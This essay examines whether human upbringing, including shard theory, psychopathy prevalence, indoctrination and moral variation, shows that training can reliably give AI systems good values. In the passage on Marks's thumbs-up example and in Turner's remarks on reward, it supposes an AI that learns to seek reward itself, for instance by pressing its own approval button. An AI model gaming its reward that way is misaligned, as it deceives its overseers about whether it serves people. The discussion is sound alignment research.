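# Psychopathy, indoctrination and moral variation as evidence on how reliably humans acquire values

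## The claim that human upbringing shows how minds acquire values

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence whose goals people can live with. One long-running dispute in the field is whether human upbringing shows how to do this. Most people grow up to care about at least some other people, although no engineer designed that concern and no parent fully controls it. Some researchers conclude that ordinary reward-driven learning can give a mind good values, and that broadly similar training could do the same for a machine. Critics doubt that the human process is dependable enough to be encouraging. They point to people who grow up without a conscience, movements that turn ordinary recruits into killers, and societies that disagree about right and wrong.

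In this dispute, a value is a lasting disposition to choose some outcomes over others. A person can know a norm without valuing what it protects. Most thieves, for example, know that theft is wrong. Value formation is the process by which a mind acquires its values within one lifetime or one training run.

### Rewards and what they strengthen

A child tells a joke at lunch, and a friend smiles. Seeing the smile activates circuits in the child's brain that respond to good events, and this response is a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and choices that led to the reward, such as sitting next to this friend or trying the joke, so that they come more readily the next time the friend is around. Many other things went through the child's head during lunch, and researchers call the process of working out which ones to strengthen credit assignment.

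A learner's reward function determines which events count as good or bad, and so whether they strengthen or weaken whatever led to them. Engineers choose a machine's reward function, whereas a human's is largely innate. In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, describes the human reward function as a list with dozens of entries, including that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good.

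The example of the smiling friend comes from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley of work by Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the center. In their account, the rewards from many such lunches create a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is near and pushes towards spending more time together. Shard theory holds that values in general are context-triggered influences on decisions, built up as rewards strengthen the thoughts that preceded them. This definition covers a liking for donuts as well as a love of justice, though Pope and Turner prefer the term "donut shard" where "value" would sound odd.

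*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, gives the full account, which starts from three assumptions about the brain. The first is that genes lay out the cortex in broad outline, but its fine wiring starts out close to random. The second is that the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense and think next and correcting its errors. The third is that inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain issue rewards, which strengthen whatever led to them.

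Pope and Turner's example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose that genes wire up one simple circuit, which gives a reward when the tongue detects sugar and the baby is hungry. The baby happens to grab the pouch and sip. The reward strengthens the grabbing, which becomes little more than a reflex to reach for juice when she sees it. Some months later she has a rough model of the room, including the parts she can't see. She happens to turn round, sees the juice and reaches for it, and now the reward also strengthens turning in situations where she believes there is juice behind her. After enough repetition, the reflexes come to depend on her beliefs about the world, and simple planning grows out of them. Meanwhile other shards are forming, perhaps one around a friendly adult. If both shards are active at once, the baby could turn back and forth between adult and juice indefinitely,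 so she needs some way to settle on a single plan. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, in which each shard adds weight to the plans that lead to the thing it formed around.

On this account, the baby comes to value juice. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that preceded the reward, and hers were about juice pouches and how to reach them, not about a sugar circuit. Pope and Turner use the same point to explain why most adults would refuse wireheading, in which a wire in the brain stimulates the reward circuits directly. An adult who loves dogs can foresee that they would neglect the dogs once wired up. If concern for people forms in the same way, a child who finds smiles rewarding can come to care about friends, and not merely about seeing smiles.

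Pope and Turner present even the juice story as speculation, and their account of concern for others is only a sketch. Perhaps an inborn circuit rewards the sight of a smile, and an inborn bias draws attention to large eyes. Acts such as helping a lost child find their parents at a fair tend to come before smiles, so the rewards would build up a concern for children's happiness and safety. These rewards mostly came face to face, so the concern should be strongest face to face. This fits the fact that most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond but do not send the same money to save a child far away. That pattern was already well known, however, so it is a weak test of the sketch. Pope and Turner also admit that they do not understand how a brain computes embarrassment after a drunken text message, since text messages are too recent for genes to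 have specified a reaction to them.

### The argument from people who exist

Turner's case for studying people began as a criticism of alignment researchers' methods. Researchers had long discussed, as a simplified problem, how to specify a machine that wants to fill the universe with diamond, and had tried to solve it with mathematical models of idealised agents. Turner pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so some process must have made them care, even if no one understands it yet. An idea about an idealised agent comes with no guarantee that it describes a real process. The same reasoning applies to people who care about other people, so researchers can study the process that produces such caring.

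Turner imagined an alien visitor who says its species solved alignment long ago. It has forgotten the details, but recalls some fairly crude reward signals and something like deep reinforcement learning, which is the training of large neural networks by reward. Before leaving, it hands over a few billion of the finished machines, which are human beings, for anyone to study. Turner thinks finding out how the aliens got that far should be the top priority of many alignment researchers.

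So far this is hard to dispute. The next claim is that the process requires only crude innate rewards and a general ability to learn, as in the story of the juice. That claim is empirical and much less secure.

Pope argued for extending this claim to machines in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Pope was responding to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting other things, so training a machine hard on an objective does not produce a machine that wants that objective. Pope replied that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It acted on genes, which set up a learning process and a reward system, and these produced values in a particular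 environment. In Pope's view, once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, knowing their evolutionary history does not help us predict what they will value.

Pope argued that AI training resembles human learning much more than it resembles evolution. Training adjusts the network directly, as experience adjusts a brain, whereas evolution could change the brain only through the genome, which has far fewer adjustable parts than a network or a brain. Human upbringing also provides far more evidence, because billions of people have grown up with different brains and in different circumstances, while the species evolved once, under pressures that nobody can now measure. Evolution also could not have made humans value genetic fitness. None of our ancestors had the concept, so none of them valued it more than others did, and selection had no variation to act on. This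 argument does not apply to friends, food and dogs, because children form those concepts early and easily.

Pope suggested that about 60% of what we believe about how training objectives relate to learned values should come from human learning, about 4% from evolution, and 36% from other sources, such as economics, game theory and experiments on machine learning. Pope described these weights as not very deeply considered, and later noted that they had shifted "quite a lot" towards results from machine learning, which weakens the case for relying mainly on evidence from humans.

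In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope gave a further reason for copying the human process. Suppose you want to reproduce a painting but don't know which of its features matter. A photograph captures the colours better than any human copyist could, but a second painter also reproduces, without trying to, the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. Nobody has a full list of what matters in human values, so Pope would rather repeat the process that produced them than copy only the parts we can already measure. Pope also thought that language model training had turned out surprisingly similar to human learning. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning added, and on this view the brain learns mostly by predicting its sensory input, with rewards steering it.

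*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces a list of the theory's nine main theses, drawn up by a researcher who posts as LawrenceC. One of them is that value formation depends heavily on the path a learner takes and relatively little on the learner's architecture. The inference from children to machines depends on the claim about architecture, but more human evidence cannot establish it, because all people have human brains. Turner has since acknowledged a difference between the two cases. Children grow fond of their friends years before they hear that the brain has a reward system, whereas a language model has already read about reward by the time its reinforcement learning starts. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about getting reward in a way that Turner had considered unlikely in 2022.

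Neither Turner nor Pope argues that because upbringing works for people, training will work for AI. Turner explicitly rejected that inference and wanted to understand the mechanism well enough to build a mind that cares about diamonds and then, by changing the process, one that cares about something else. Pope wrote that looking at humans does not show alignment to be easy. They were also careful in what they claimed about people, writing that the human process "reliably" produces minds that care about things in the real world, but produces minds that care about each other "at least some of the time, with non-negligible probability". Other optimists have gone further, claiming that the reward system reliably gives every human being empathy for friends and acquaintances, and that similarly simple rewards might therefore align a human-level machine. A few million callous people would be evidence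 against that claim about every human being, but would be consistent with what Turner and Pope wrote.

### What genes can specify

Much of the support for the idea that crude rewards suffice comes from an argument about genes that Turner made in the same series. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. After training, the network will contain some concept of a tree, encoded among its connections in a form nobody could have foreseen. Before training, that concept does not exist, so the engineers cannot write code in advance that detects thoughts about trees and rewards them. Turner argued that the genome has the same limitation in shaping the brain. A baby's genes are fixed at conception, long before she has any idea of death, family or being cheated, and where those ideas end up in her brain depends on how she learns. So no gene can build a circuit that fires exactly when she is thinking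 about her family.

Genes can connect circuits to the senses because the nerves from the eye and the tongue run to predictable places. They could easily specify a detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina. Anything more abstract would have to develop from simple signals like that one.

An obvious workaround is that the concept of a person might form in roughly the same place in everybody's brain, so that genes could wire a circuit to it. Turner replied that the brains of people blind from birth assign functions to regions very differently, so the concept probably forms somewhere else and the circuit would miss it. Either blind people would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to supply, or the circuit was never an important cause of that concern. Turner put the chance of some other workaround at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with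 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then cut it to 3%.

Those estimates are subjective, and some of Turner's readers thought them far too low. One pointed to imprinting, in which a duckling learns to follow its mother. A crude inborn detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing at one early stage, and learning can take over from there, so nothing has to locate a finished concept in an adult brain. Another reader noted that animals had working systems for hunger, danger and mating long before they had large brains, and that genes could attach new learning to those systems through bodily feelings. Both proposals would let genes steer people towards something as abstract as love of family without containing a description of it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has criticised shard theory on the grounds that values are partly heritable. This objection is weaker than it looks, because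 mathematical skill is also heritable even though genes don't encode mathematical concepts.

If Turner is right, people learn most of their values, and the inborn part may be short and simple enough for engineers to write something like it. But if the critics are right, a child's kindness may depend on inherited circuitry that no one has yet described.

### The objection from people who turn out badly

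The argument starts from people in whom the process worked, but it does not work in everyone. Some adults understand what hurts other people and do not mind. Psychologists measure this as psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct. Such people have human brains and human upbringings, so the process sometimes fails, and it matters a great deal whether it fails in one person in a thousand or one in five.

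Some people do acquire ordinary concern for others, but a cult, an armed group or a state later teaches them to withhold it from some class of victims. These cases raise doubts about how durable values are once acquired. A machine that abandoned its good values the first time someone tried hard to persuade it would be little better than one that never had them.

The third part of the objection is that even if upbringing usually succeeds by local standards, the values it instils may not be good. Societies teach children to honour different things and care about different people. If values depend heavily on the learner's path, as shard theorists themselves maintain, upbringing may simply pass on the values of whoever controls the rewards. Its success would then show that training is powerful, without showing that the results will be good.

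All three reflect a suspicion that human kindness depends on innate machinery. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that people mostly behave decently because of an innate "Approval Reward". A machine would not have this reward unless somebody built it, so human decency offers less reassurance about machines than it seems to. Shard theorists cannot dismiss this argument, because their own sketch begins with an inborn reward for smiles. The two sides disagree about how much innate machinery kindness requires and how elaborate it has to be.

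Defenders of the argument reply to the charge that people vary too much to learn from by saying that this variation supports their case. A participant in the online discussion of the 2022 essays, who credited the point to Pope, asked readers to picture 1,024 people chosen at random and ranked by how much they care about others. The top person would care much more than the middle one. Picking one person out of 1,024 takes only ten halvings, or ten bits of selection, so a fairly small change to whatever produces caring should yield a much more caring mind. By contrast, people do not differ at all in their ability to fly, so selecting among them could not produce a flier. The commenter reasoned that if better values were so hard to produce, people would differ in kindness far less than they do.

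Another participant took the reasoning to an extreme. Minds drawn at random from all possible minds should offer even more variety to select from, but almost none of them would care about anyone, so picking the best of a thousand would achieve nothing. The ten halvings are worthwhile because humans start out so far above a random mind. A practical difficulty is that ranking people whose values have already formed identifies the kindest of them without revealing what made them kind, and a trainer can use the gap only if the trainer can control its causes. A difference in how parents respond to a toddler might be such a cause, but a difference in an inherited circuit would be useful only to someone who had already built the circuit.

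## Deciding what counts as acquiring values reliably

The claim that humans reliably acquire good values can be about at least four things. The first is the pass rate, or the share of people who end up with acceptable values after an ordinary upbringing. If a town raises a hundred children and ninety-five become adults their neighbours consider decent, the pass rate is 95%. The second is durability, or how well values survive hostile pressure. If a militia recruiter later persuades thirty of the ninety-five to burn down a village across the river, their values were not durable. The third is convergence, or how far different environments lead to the same values. Had the same children grown up in that village, they might have been just as decent but honoured other gods and despised other people. The fourth is the ceiling, or how good the best outcomes are. For example, two of the hundred might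 give most of their income to strangers.

A process can do well on one measure and badly on another. A state that controls every school might achieve near-perfect convergence on hatred of a minority. Two villages might agree on little beyond rules against murder and theft, yet both would have a high pass rate if those rules were the only standard. A value can also seem more durable than it is if it has rarely been challenged. A value with a 99% chance of surviving each attempt to overturn it has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred independent attempts.

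In much of the dispute about human upbringing, people answer a claim about one measure with evidence about another. For example, the argument that a trainer could make use of the gap between the kindest person in 1,024 and the median depends on the ceiling. Evidence that some people are callous lowers the estimated pass rate but doesn't change the ceiling.

### How the standard changes the figure

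In mathematical terms, the pass rate is a conditional probability:

P(values fall in the acceptable set | genes, environment)

The vertical bar means "given". The acceptable set contains every combination of values that we would count as a success. A single figure for humanity averages over the genes and environments people happen to have, so it may not hold for others. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Sam Marks guessed that people learn to value cooperation partly because they must deal with many others about as capable as themselves. If so, even a perfectly measured human pass rate would depend on the presence of such equals.

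Unlike the other terms, the acceptable set can't be measured. Somebody has to choose it, and that choice can matter more than any fact about the people. One example is a hypothetical town of 1,000 free adults in a country where slavery is legal.

| Group | Number | Harms no neighbours | Shares parents' values | Follows local norms | Cares impartially about strangers and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
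| Conventional, like their parents | 700 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Conventional, but left their parents' faith | 200 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Criminals from honest families | 40 | no | no | no | no |
| Criminals from criminal families | 30 | no | yes | no | no |
| Hide runaway slaves, indifferent to animals | 20 | yes | no | no | no |
| Hide runaway slaves, care equally about strangers and animals | 10 | yes | no | no | yes |
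| **Pass rate** | **1,000** | **93%** | **73%** | **90%** | **1%** |

The pass rate ranges from 93% to 1% across the columns, although the townspeople are the same in each. How we define the single word "neighbour" can also change the rate a lot. The 93% counts only free people as neighbours. If 400 of the conventional townspeople own slaves, and we count the slaves as neighbours too, the figure drops to 53%.

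A law-abiding slaveholder in this town pays his debts, loves his children and believes what his father believed. He passes every test but the last, and by his society's standards his upbringing was a success. The people who hide runaways fail the test of local norms by doing what most readers today would admire. So a high rate of norm-following shows that upbringing transmits norms effectively, which is bad when those norms support slavery.

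The slaveholder also satisfies Turner and Pope's cautious claim that the human process produces minds that care about each other at least some of the time. He cares about some people, and the claim requires no more than that.

### Who chooses the target

One way to avoid choosing a standard is to defer to whatever people want. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn against treating this as the obvious answer for AI. They point out that some people are sadists, and that humanity's moral record suggests a machine aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They distinguish psychological targets, such as what people prefer or would prefer if better informed, from procedural ones, such as the result of a vote, and normative ones, such as acting with compassion or benefiting all sentient beings. Preferences are the easiest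 target to measure, because social scientists already have methods for measuring them, but not necessarily the right one. Because people's preferences conflict, someone still has to choose a procedure for combining them.

The fact that nearly everyone acquires a value would not show that it is good either. Evolutionary debunking arguments give one reason why, though they are very controversial. They hold that natural selection favored values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Dale and Saad explain the arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief, the belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Other philosophers have used such arguments against particular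 values, including egoism, the desire for retribution and the habit of ranking humans above animals. Some critics object that the arguments would undermine many ordinary beliefs as well.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* observes that people chase prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces, so they seem to want status itself and not just physical signs of it, such as long gazes. If so, humans acquire the desire for status very reliably, but few people would call it a moral value.

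### Values as a product of status competition

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, argued in 2021 that status shapes most people's morality as well. Dai thought that few people besides moral philosophers are unsure what is right and eager to work it out by reasoning, though alignment researchers often picture people this way. Dai drew instead on *The Status Game*, a book by the journalist Will Storr. In Storr's account, people display virtue to earn their group's approval, which nudges them into putting other members' interests before their own. Storr holds that people inherit little more than instructions to appear virtuous and favour their own group, so what counts as virtue varies widely between societies. Standards also change over time. Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, was an antisemite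 who wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children.

On this view, upbringing will do well at teaching local norms almost everywhere but do poorly at making people's values converge. Reflection may not help much. Dai warned that if people ask a powerful and obedient AI to make them more moral, they may partly mean that they want fewer doubts about the beliefs they already hold. For this reason, part of Dai was more afraid of many futures in which alignment succeeds than of one in which a machine simply wipes out life.

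One commenter replied that philosophers play status games too, in a group that rewards different things, and Dai agreed. The same commenter's more damaging objection was that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and include some concern for others, while status competition mainly affects the values they profess. If so, people's real values differ less than the moral codes they profess. The commenter offered little evidence for this, and Dai answered that weak concern for others has not stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality.

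Dai's account also doesn't settle whether a value that began in a wish for approval remains only that. Under shard theory, it may not, since a child who enjoys praise for sharing could come to care whether other children go hungry. Storr may therefore be right about how moral learning starts but wrong about what people end up wanting.

### Values pursued to extremes

The most demanding test of someone's values is what they would do with unlimited power. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an argument that Yudkowsky uses against AI also applies to people. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, meaning that a mind with almost the right values could produce a worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. This is because two ways of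 scoring outcomes can agree in familiar cases but disagree in extreme ones, where a powerful optimiser would search. Yudkowsky's followers call a machine with such alien goals a paperclipper, after an imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

Carlsmith notes that people's values also diverge when taken to extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both may give to the same charity, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endlessly repeated perfect experience that Yudkowsky considers worthless. By Yudkowsky's standard, most humans might therefore be paperclippers from one another's point of view, and almost no one would pass.

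The usual response is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and it is hard to see what data could test it, since nobody has completed that reflection. Yudkowsky has suggested that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if they would, when fully informed, take a pill that made them care about others, but he conceded that some might refuse it.

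Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips, and that much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone at all as its dictator. One participant in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion of the essay, developed this point by imagining a world where everybody wants tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. The participant argued that these people could still all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone, because each person's values would only need to be included, without being in control. Another participant suggested that abstract theories exaggerate our differences, since people who disagree about sacrificing one life to save ten might act much more alike if they had to make such decisions regularly.

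The most interesting reply in that discussion concerned people who want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. However hard such a person pursued their values, the result would not drift away from what others value, because others' wishes are part of the goal. This would answer the fragility argument, but only for people whose concern for others is broad and stable. The participant who proposed it added the condition that we "pick the right human", so the reply is about the best humans and offers no reassurance about the median person, let alone the slaveholder.

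A machine may not need to meet so high a standard. In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that safety will depend mostly on whether an AI refuses to take rogue actions, and much less on whether it wants the same long-term future as we do. Dale and Saad also let the target vary with context. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner might reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not be subject to one person's whims. So it is worth measuring how reliably humans meet a modest standard, such as not harming others, provided nobody cites the result as proof that people could safely hold unlimited power.

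### Conduct and value

Harming no neighbours and following norms are conduct, but the pass rate concerns values, which conduct reveals only in part. Three shopkeepers may all give correct change, one because she would hate to cheat a customer, another because she fears a fine, and the third because she has never thought about cheating. They will behave differently only if a confused customer hands over too much money and nobody is watching.

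Carlsmith's readers disagreed about how much ordinary good behaviour depends on people's values. One argued that business depends on trust, and that it would be a catastrophe if most people stole and lied whenever they felt sure of getting away with it. Another replied that even entirely selfish people would obey the law and trade honestly, because they would lose more from punishment and a bad reputation than they would gain from most frauds. Neither offered data. If selfishness is enough to keep people honest, a low crime rate is weak evidence that people care about others, because a well-policed society of selfish people would also have one.

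People can also learn to imitate concern. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College describes sociopaths who feel no empathy but work out intellectually how to react to other people's emotions, and who still do harm. Byrnes makes the related point that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain does not necessarily erase it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose asked in reply how anyone knows that the brain is not erasing such desires, which is a fair question because desires that fade without being mentioned leave no record.

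Marks described the same difficulty in machines. Suppose an AI receives a reward whenever a person presses a thumbs-up button, and during training people press it only when they are happy. The AI might come to value people's happiness or button presses, and it would behave the same way in training either way. To tell which it learned, we would have to see how it acts when it can get the button pressed without making anyone happy, such as by pressing it itself.

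Crime records are an imperfect measure of people's values because they count conduct. They miss callous people who find honesty profitable and include caring people who stole while addicted or fought under threat. Anyone who knows the norm can give the expected answers on a questionnaire about feelings. Physical reactions to another person's pain, such as sweating or activity in particular brain regions, are harder to fake, but a person can be moved by suffering without choosing to relieve it.

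Choices are most informative about people's values when kindness requires sacrifice and brings no credit. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only 31 of them anonymous, as a sign that people give for status. But someone who donates a kidney to a brother can hardly do so anonymously, and a donor who enjoys the credit may also want the patient to live. A better test would compare what the same people do with and without an audience. Behaviour in new situations is also informative, because someone who values what a norm protects will often extend it to cases that no rule covers, whereas someone who has only memorised the rule has no reason to.

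Psychopathy scales combine scores for feeling with scores for conduct, so two people can get the same total while differing greatly in how much they care about others.

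## Counting the people who lack concern for others

Researchers who want to know how many people lack concern for others usually count psychopaths. Their standard tool is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews someone, often a prisoner, and reads their files, then scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies somewhat and 2 if it fully applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. North American researchers generally classify anyone who scores 30 or more as a psychopath, while many European researchers use 25.

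### What the checklist measures

Most of the items fall into two groups, or factors, as Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan explain in *Psychopathy* (2018), a collection of philosophical and empirical papers. Factor 1 has four items about dealings with others (charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation) and four about emotions (lack of remorse, shallow feeling, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility). Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible way of life and a record of antisocial behaviour, including juvenile delinquency and breaking the terms of a conditional release. Two items, about promiscuity and short marriages, belong to neither factor.

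The four emotional items bear most directly on concern for others, but they account for only 8 of the 40 points. A person who scored zero on all four could still reach 32 and count as a psychopath. Someone with full marks on every Factor 1 item and zero on the others would score 16, well below even the European cut-off. Such extreme cases must be rare, because the traits tend to occur together.

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped Hare's, thought that psychopaths lacked remorse and love beneath a normal, often charming exterior, and that many of them never committed a crime. Hare kept most of Cleckley's traits, but he developed the checklist with prisoners and gave criminality more weight.

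The main American manual of mental disorders does not list psychopathy as a formal diagnosis. Its nearest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which depends mostly on conduct such as rule-breaking and aggression. Green, a forensic psychologist, points out in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* that the two do not always coincide. A man who gets into fights every weekend but feels very guilty afterwards might have the disorder without being a psychopath. A cold executive who has never broken a law would be closer to Cleckley's idea of a psychopath, but would not have the disorder.

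Few people outside prisons and hospitals have a file for an assessor to read. Hare and colleagues produced a 12-item screening version that doesn't need one, but most researchers who study the general population use questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Dishonest people may not answer these questionnaires truthfully.

### How many people pass the cut-off

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people. The pooled estimate of prevalence was 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%. Rates in individual samples ranged from zero to 21%, far more variation than chance would produce. The table gives the paper's estimates for different groups and the prison figures collected for comparison.

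| Group | Share classified as psychopaths |
|---|---|
| General population, all measures | 4.5% |
| General population, Hare's checklists only | 1.2% |
| General population, other measures only | 5.4% |
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% |
| Men in the general population | 7.9% |
| Women in the general population | 2.9% |
| Male prisoners, Hare's checklists | 15–25% |
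| Female prisoners, Hare's checklists | 10–12% |
| Homicide offenders, Hare's checklist | 27.8% |

The 1.2% figure comes from the most thorough method, but its confidence interval runs from zero to 3.7%. Some of the samples behind it were also unusual. One consisted of 224 Canadian men without antisocial personality disorder, so it left out many of the people most likely to score high. When Sanz-García and colleagues analyzed the types of measure and sample together, the effect of the sample remained significant, but the effect of the measure just missed statistical significance. The gap between 1.2% and 5.4% may therefore be partly due to differences in who took part.

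The high figure for organisations is weak evidence that business attracts psychopaths. It comes from three studies with 668 people in total, including American managers, Australian purchasing professionals and staff at an advertising agency. The student figure is also odd, and Sanz-García and colleagues suggest it may depend on what the students were studying.

Among people with psychopathy, men outnumber women both in prisons and in the general population, though only six studies contributed to the general-population comparison. Green warns that researchers developed the main tools for measuring psychopathy by studying male prisoners. If callous women manipulate people more often than they assault them, those tools could miss some of these women.

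Prisoners have much higher rates than other people, partly because the checklist gives points for crimes, which a callous person outside prison may never have committed. The rate also varies between institutions. The more recent study *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* reports that about 7.5% of 590 people reached the cut-off of 30. For the general population, the later review *Is it good to be bad?* gives a range of 1% to 3%, which is not far from the strict estimate.

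### Moving the cut-off

A count of psychopaths would be easier to interpret if they were a distinct type, as people with measles are. Statisticians can test for this. If there were two types, nearly everyone with a low psychopathy score would be an ordinary person, nearly everyone with a high score would be a psychopath, and people with middling scores would be a mixture. Within that mixture, callousness would be a strong clue to someone's type, and so to whether they also lie a great deal. Callousness and lying should therefore be most closely related among people with middling scores. If people differ only in degree, there should be no such peak.

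In 2007, Jean-Pierre Guay and colleagues ran tests of this general kind on the scores of nearly 5,000 male prisoners, and the results favoured a continuum. Sanz-García and colleagues judge that most other research supports this, including work that describes psychopathy as an extreme combination of ordinary personality traits. Height is also a continuum, with no natural boundary between very tall people and everyone else, so the number of very tall people depends on where we draw the line.

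The choice of cutoff score can change the measured rate of psychopathy several-fold. Of the 35 men in the pilot study *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one scored at least 30 and another four scored between 25 and 29. The rate in this group is therefore 3% with the usual American cutoff of 30 and 14% with the European cutoff of 25, though 35 men are too few to establish a rate for prisons.

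Questionnaires have a similar problem, because the count depends on the cutoff score. Researchers often convert the results to a scale on which the average person in a reference group scores 50 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10. Among the studies that Sanz-García and colleagues combined, a Belgian team counted people who scored above 70, while an Australian team counted people who scored 65 or more. If scores follow a bell curve, the Belgian cutoff would classify 2.3% of the reference group as psychopaths, and the Australian cutoff would classify 6.7%.

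These percentages would stay the same if everyone in the reference group became twice as kind, because the scale would shift with them. A cut-off of this kind can show whether advertising staff are more callous than the people they are compared with, but not how many people lack adequate concern for others, because nobody has specified how much concern is adequate.

### Words for such people elsewhere

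Almost all of these figures come from rich Western countries, so they don't show whether such people exist everywhere. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Psychiatric labeling in cross-cultural perspective* (1976), in which the anthropologist Jane Murphy argued against the view that mental illness is merely a label societies attach to people who break their rules. She reported that Yupik speakers near the Bering Strait had a word, *kunlangeta*, for someone who knows what to do but does not do it. They might apply it to a man who repeatedly lied, cheated and stole, and took sexual advantage of women while the other men were away hunting. When Murphy asked what the group would once have done with such a man, a Yupik speaker answered that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking. The Yoruba of Nigeria had a comparable word, *arankan*, for a malicious and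 stubborn person who always goes their own way regardless of others.

The Yupik definition closely matches the distinction between knowing a norm and valuing what it protects. It also makes it unlikely that North American prison psychologists invented the whole idea. But two words from two societies are not enough to establish that every society has such people, or to estimate how common such people are. The descriptions are also mostly about conduct, so they leave open whether a *kunlangeta* felt nothing for the people he robbed or felt sorry for them and robbed them anyway.

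The psychologist David Cooke, writing in Jurjako and colleagues' collection, sees similar clusters of traits in the Psalms, Chaucer and the Icelandic sagas. This is weaker evidence than Murphy's, because a reader who knows what to look for can find most kinds of villain in so much literature.

### Doubts about the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen thinks the diagnosis of psychopathy itself is probably a mistake. *Psychopathy Unmasked* (Larsen, 2025) reviews research published between 1980 and 2024 on five common claims about psychopaths, including that they are unusually dangerous and have abnormal brains. Larsen concluded that the evidence either fails to support these claims or refutes them. According to Larsen, people with the diagnosis are not much more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy. Larsen calls psychopathy a "zombie idea" because it keeps gaining believers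 after being scientifically discredited, and adds that nobody has ever documented a clear case of a person who fits the whole description.

Studies of empathy pose the biggest problem for defenders of the diagnosis. Green describes a review of 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists, in which 89% of the tests did not show that people with psychopathic traits had less empathy than others. Green replies that the tests were too narrow. Many asked people to recognise emotions in photographs of faces or to respond to imaginary situations, and someone can recognise distress without caring about it. A psychopath might also have ordinary empathy but switch it off when it gets in the way.

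Green is right that recognising a feeling is different from being moved by it. But if a psychopath can pass every empathy test by switching empathy on, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. Small samples are a more testable explanation. The studies averaged 87 participants. If the true correlation between psychopathy scores and empathy were −0.2, which is fairly weak, a study of that size would miss it a little more than half the time. Small samples could explain many of the failures to find a deficit, but 89% is too many if the tests were sound and the deficit were large.

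In a 2018 paper in Jurjako and colleagues' collection, Larsen had earlier considered whether the checklist is too inclusive, so that researchers who think they are studying psychopaths are mostly studying other offenders. That would partly vindicate the diagnosis, because averaging would hide the deficits of the few real psychopaths. The explanation fits the way the checklist is scored, since a long criminal record can make up for a fairly ordinary emotional life. It would also mean that even the 1.2% figure is too high as a count of people who lack concern for others.

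Defenders of the checklist point to its success at predicting violence. In 2020, a group of 12 experts warned American courts against using it to predict serious prison violence when deciding on death sentences. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* that the experts had read the evidence selectively. The paper discloses that Hare, a co-author, receives royalties from the checklist. Olver and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which scores had a correlation of 0.17 with physical violence in prison, and calculate that violent prisoners score almost three points higher than others. They call this a small to medium effect and argue that it is useful alongside other information.

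That may justify some uses of the checklist in prisons, but it is poor evidence that the checklist detects a lack of concern. In another analysis that Olver and colleagues cite, the correlation with prison violence was 0.12 for Factor 1, which contains the emotional items, and 0.22 for Factor 2, which contains the record of bad behaviour. Much of the checklist's predictive power may come from the fact that people who have often behaved badly tend to do so again.

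### What the count implies for the pass rate

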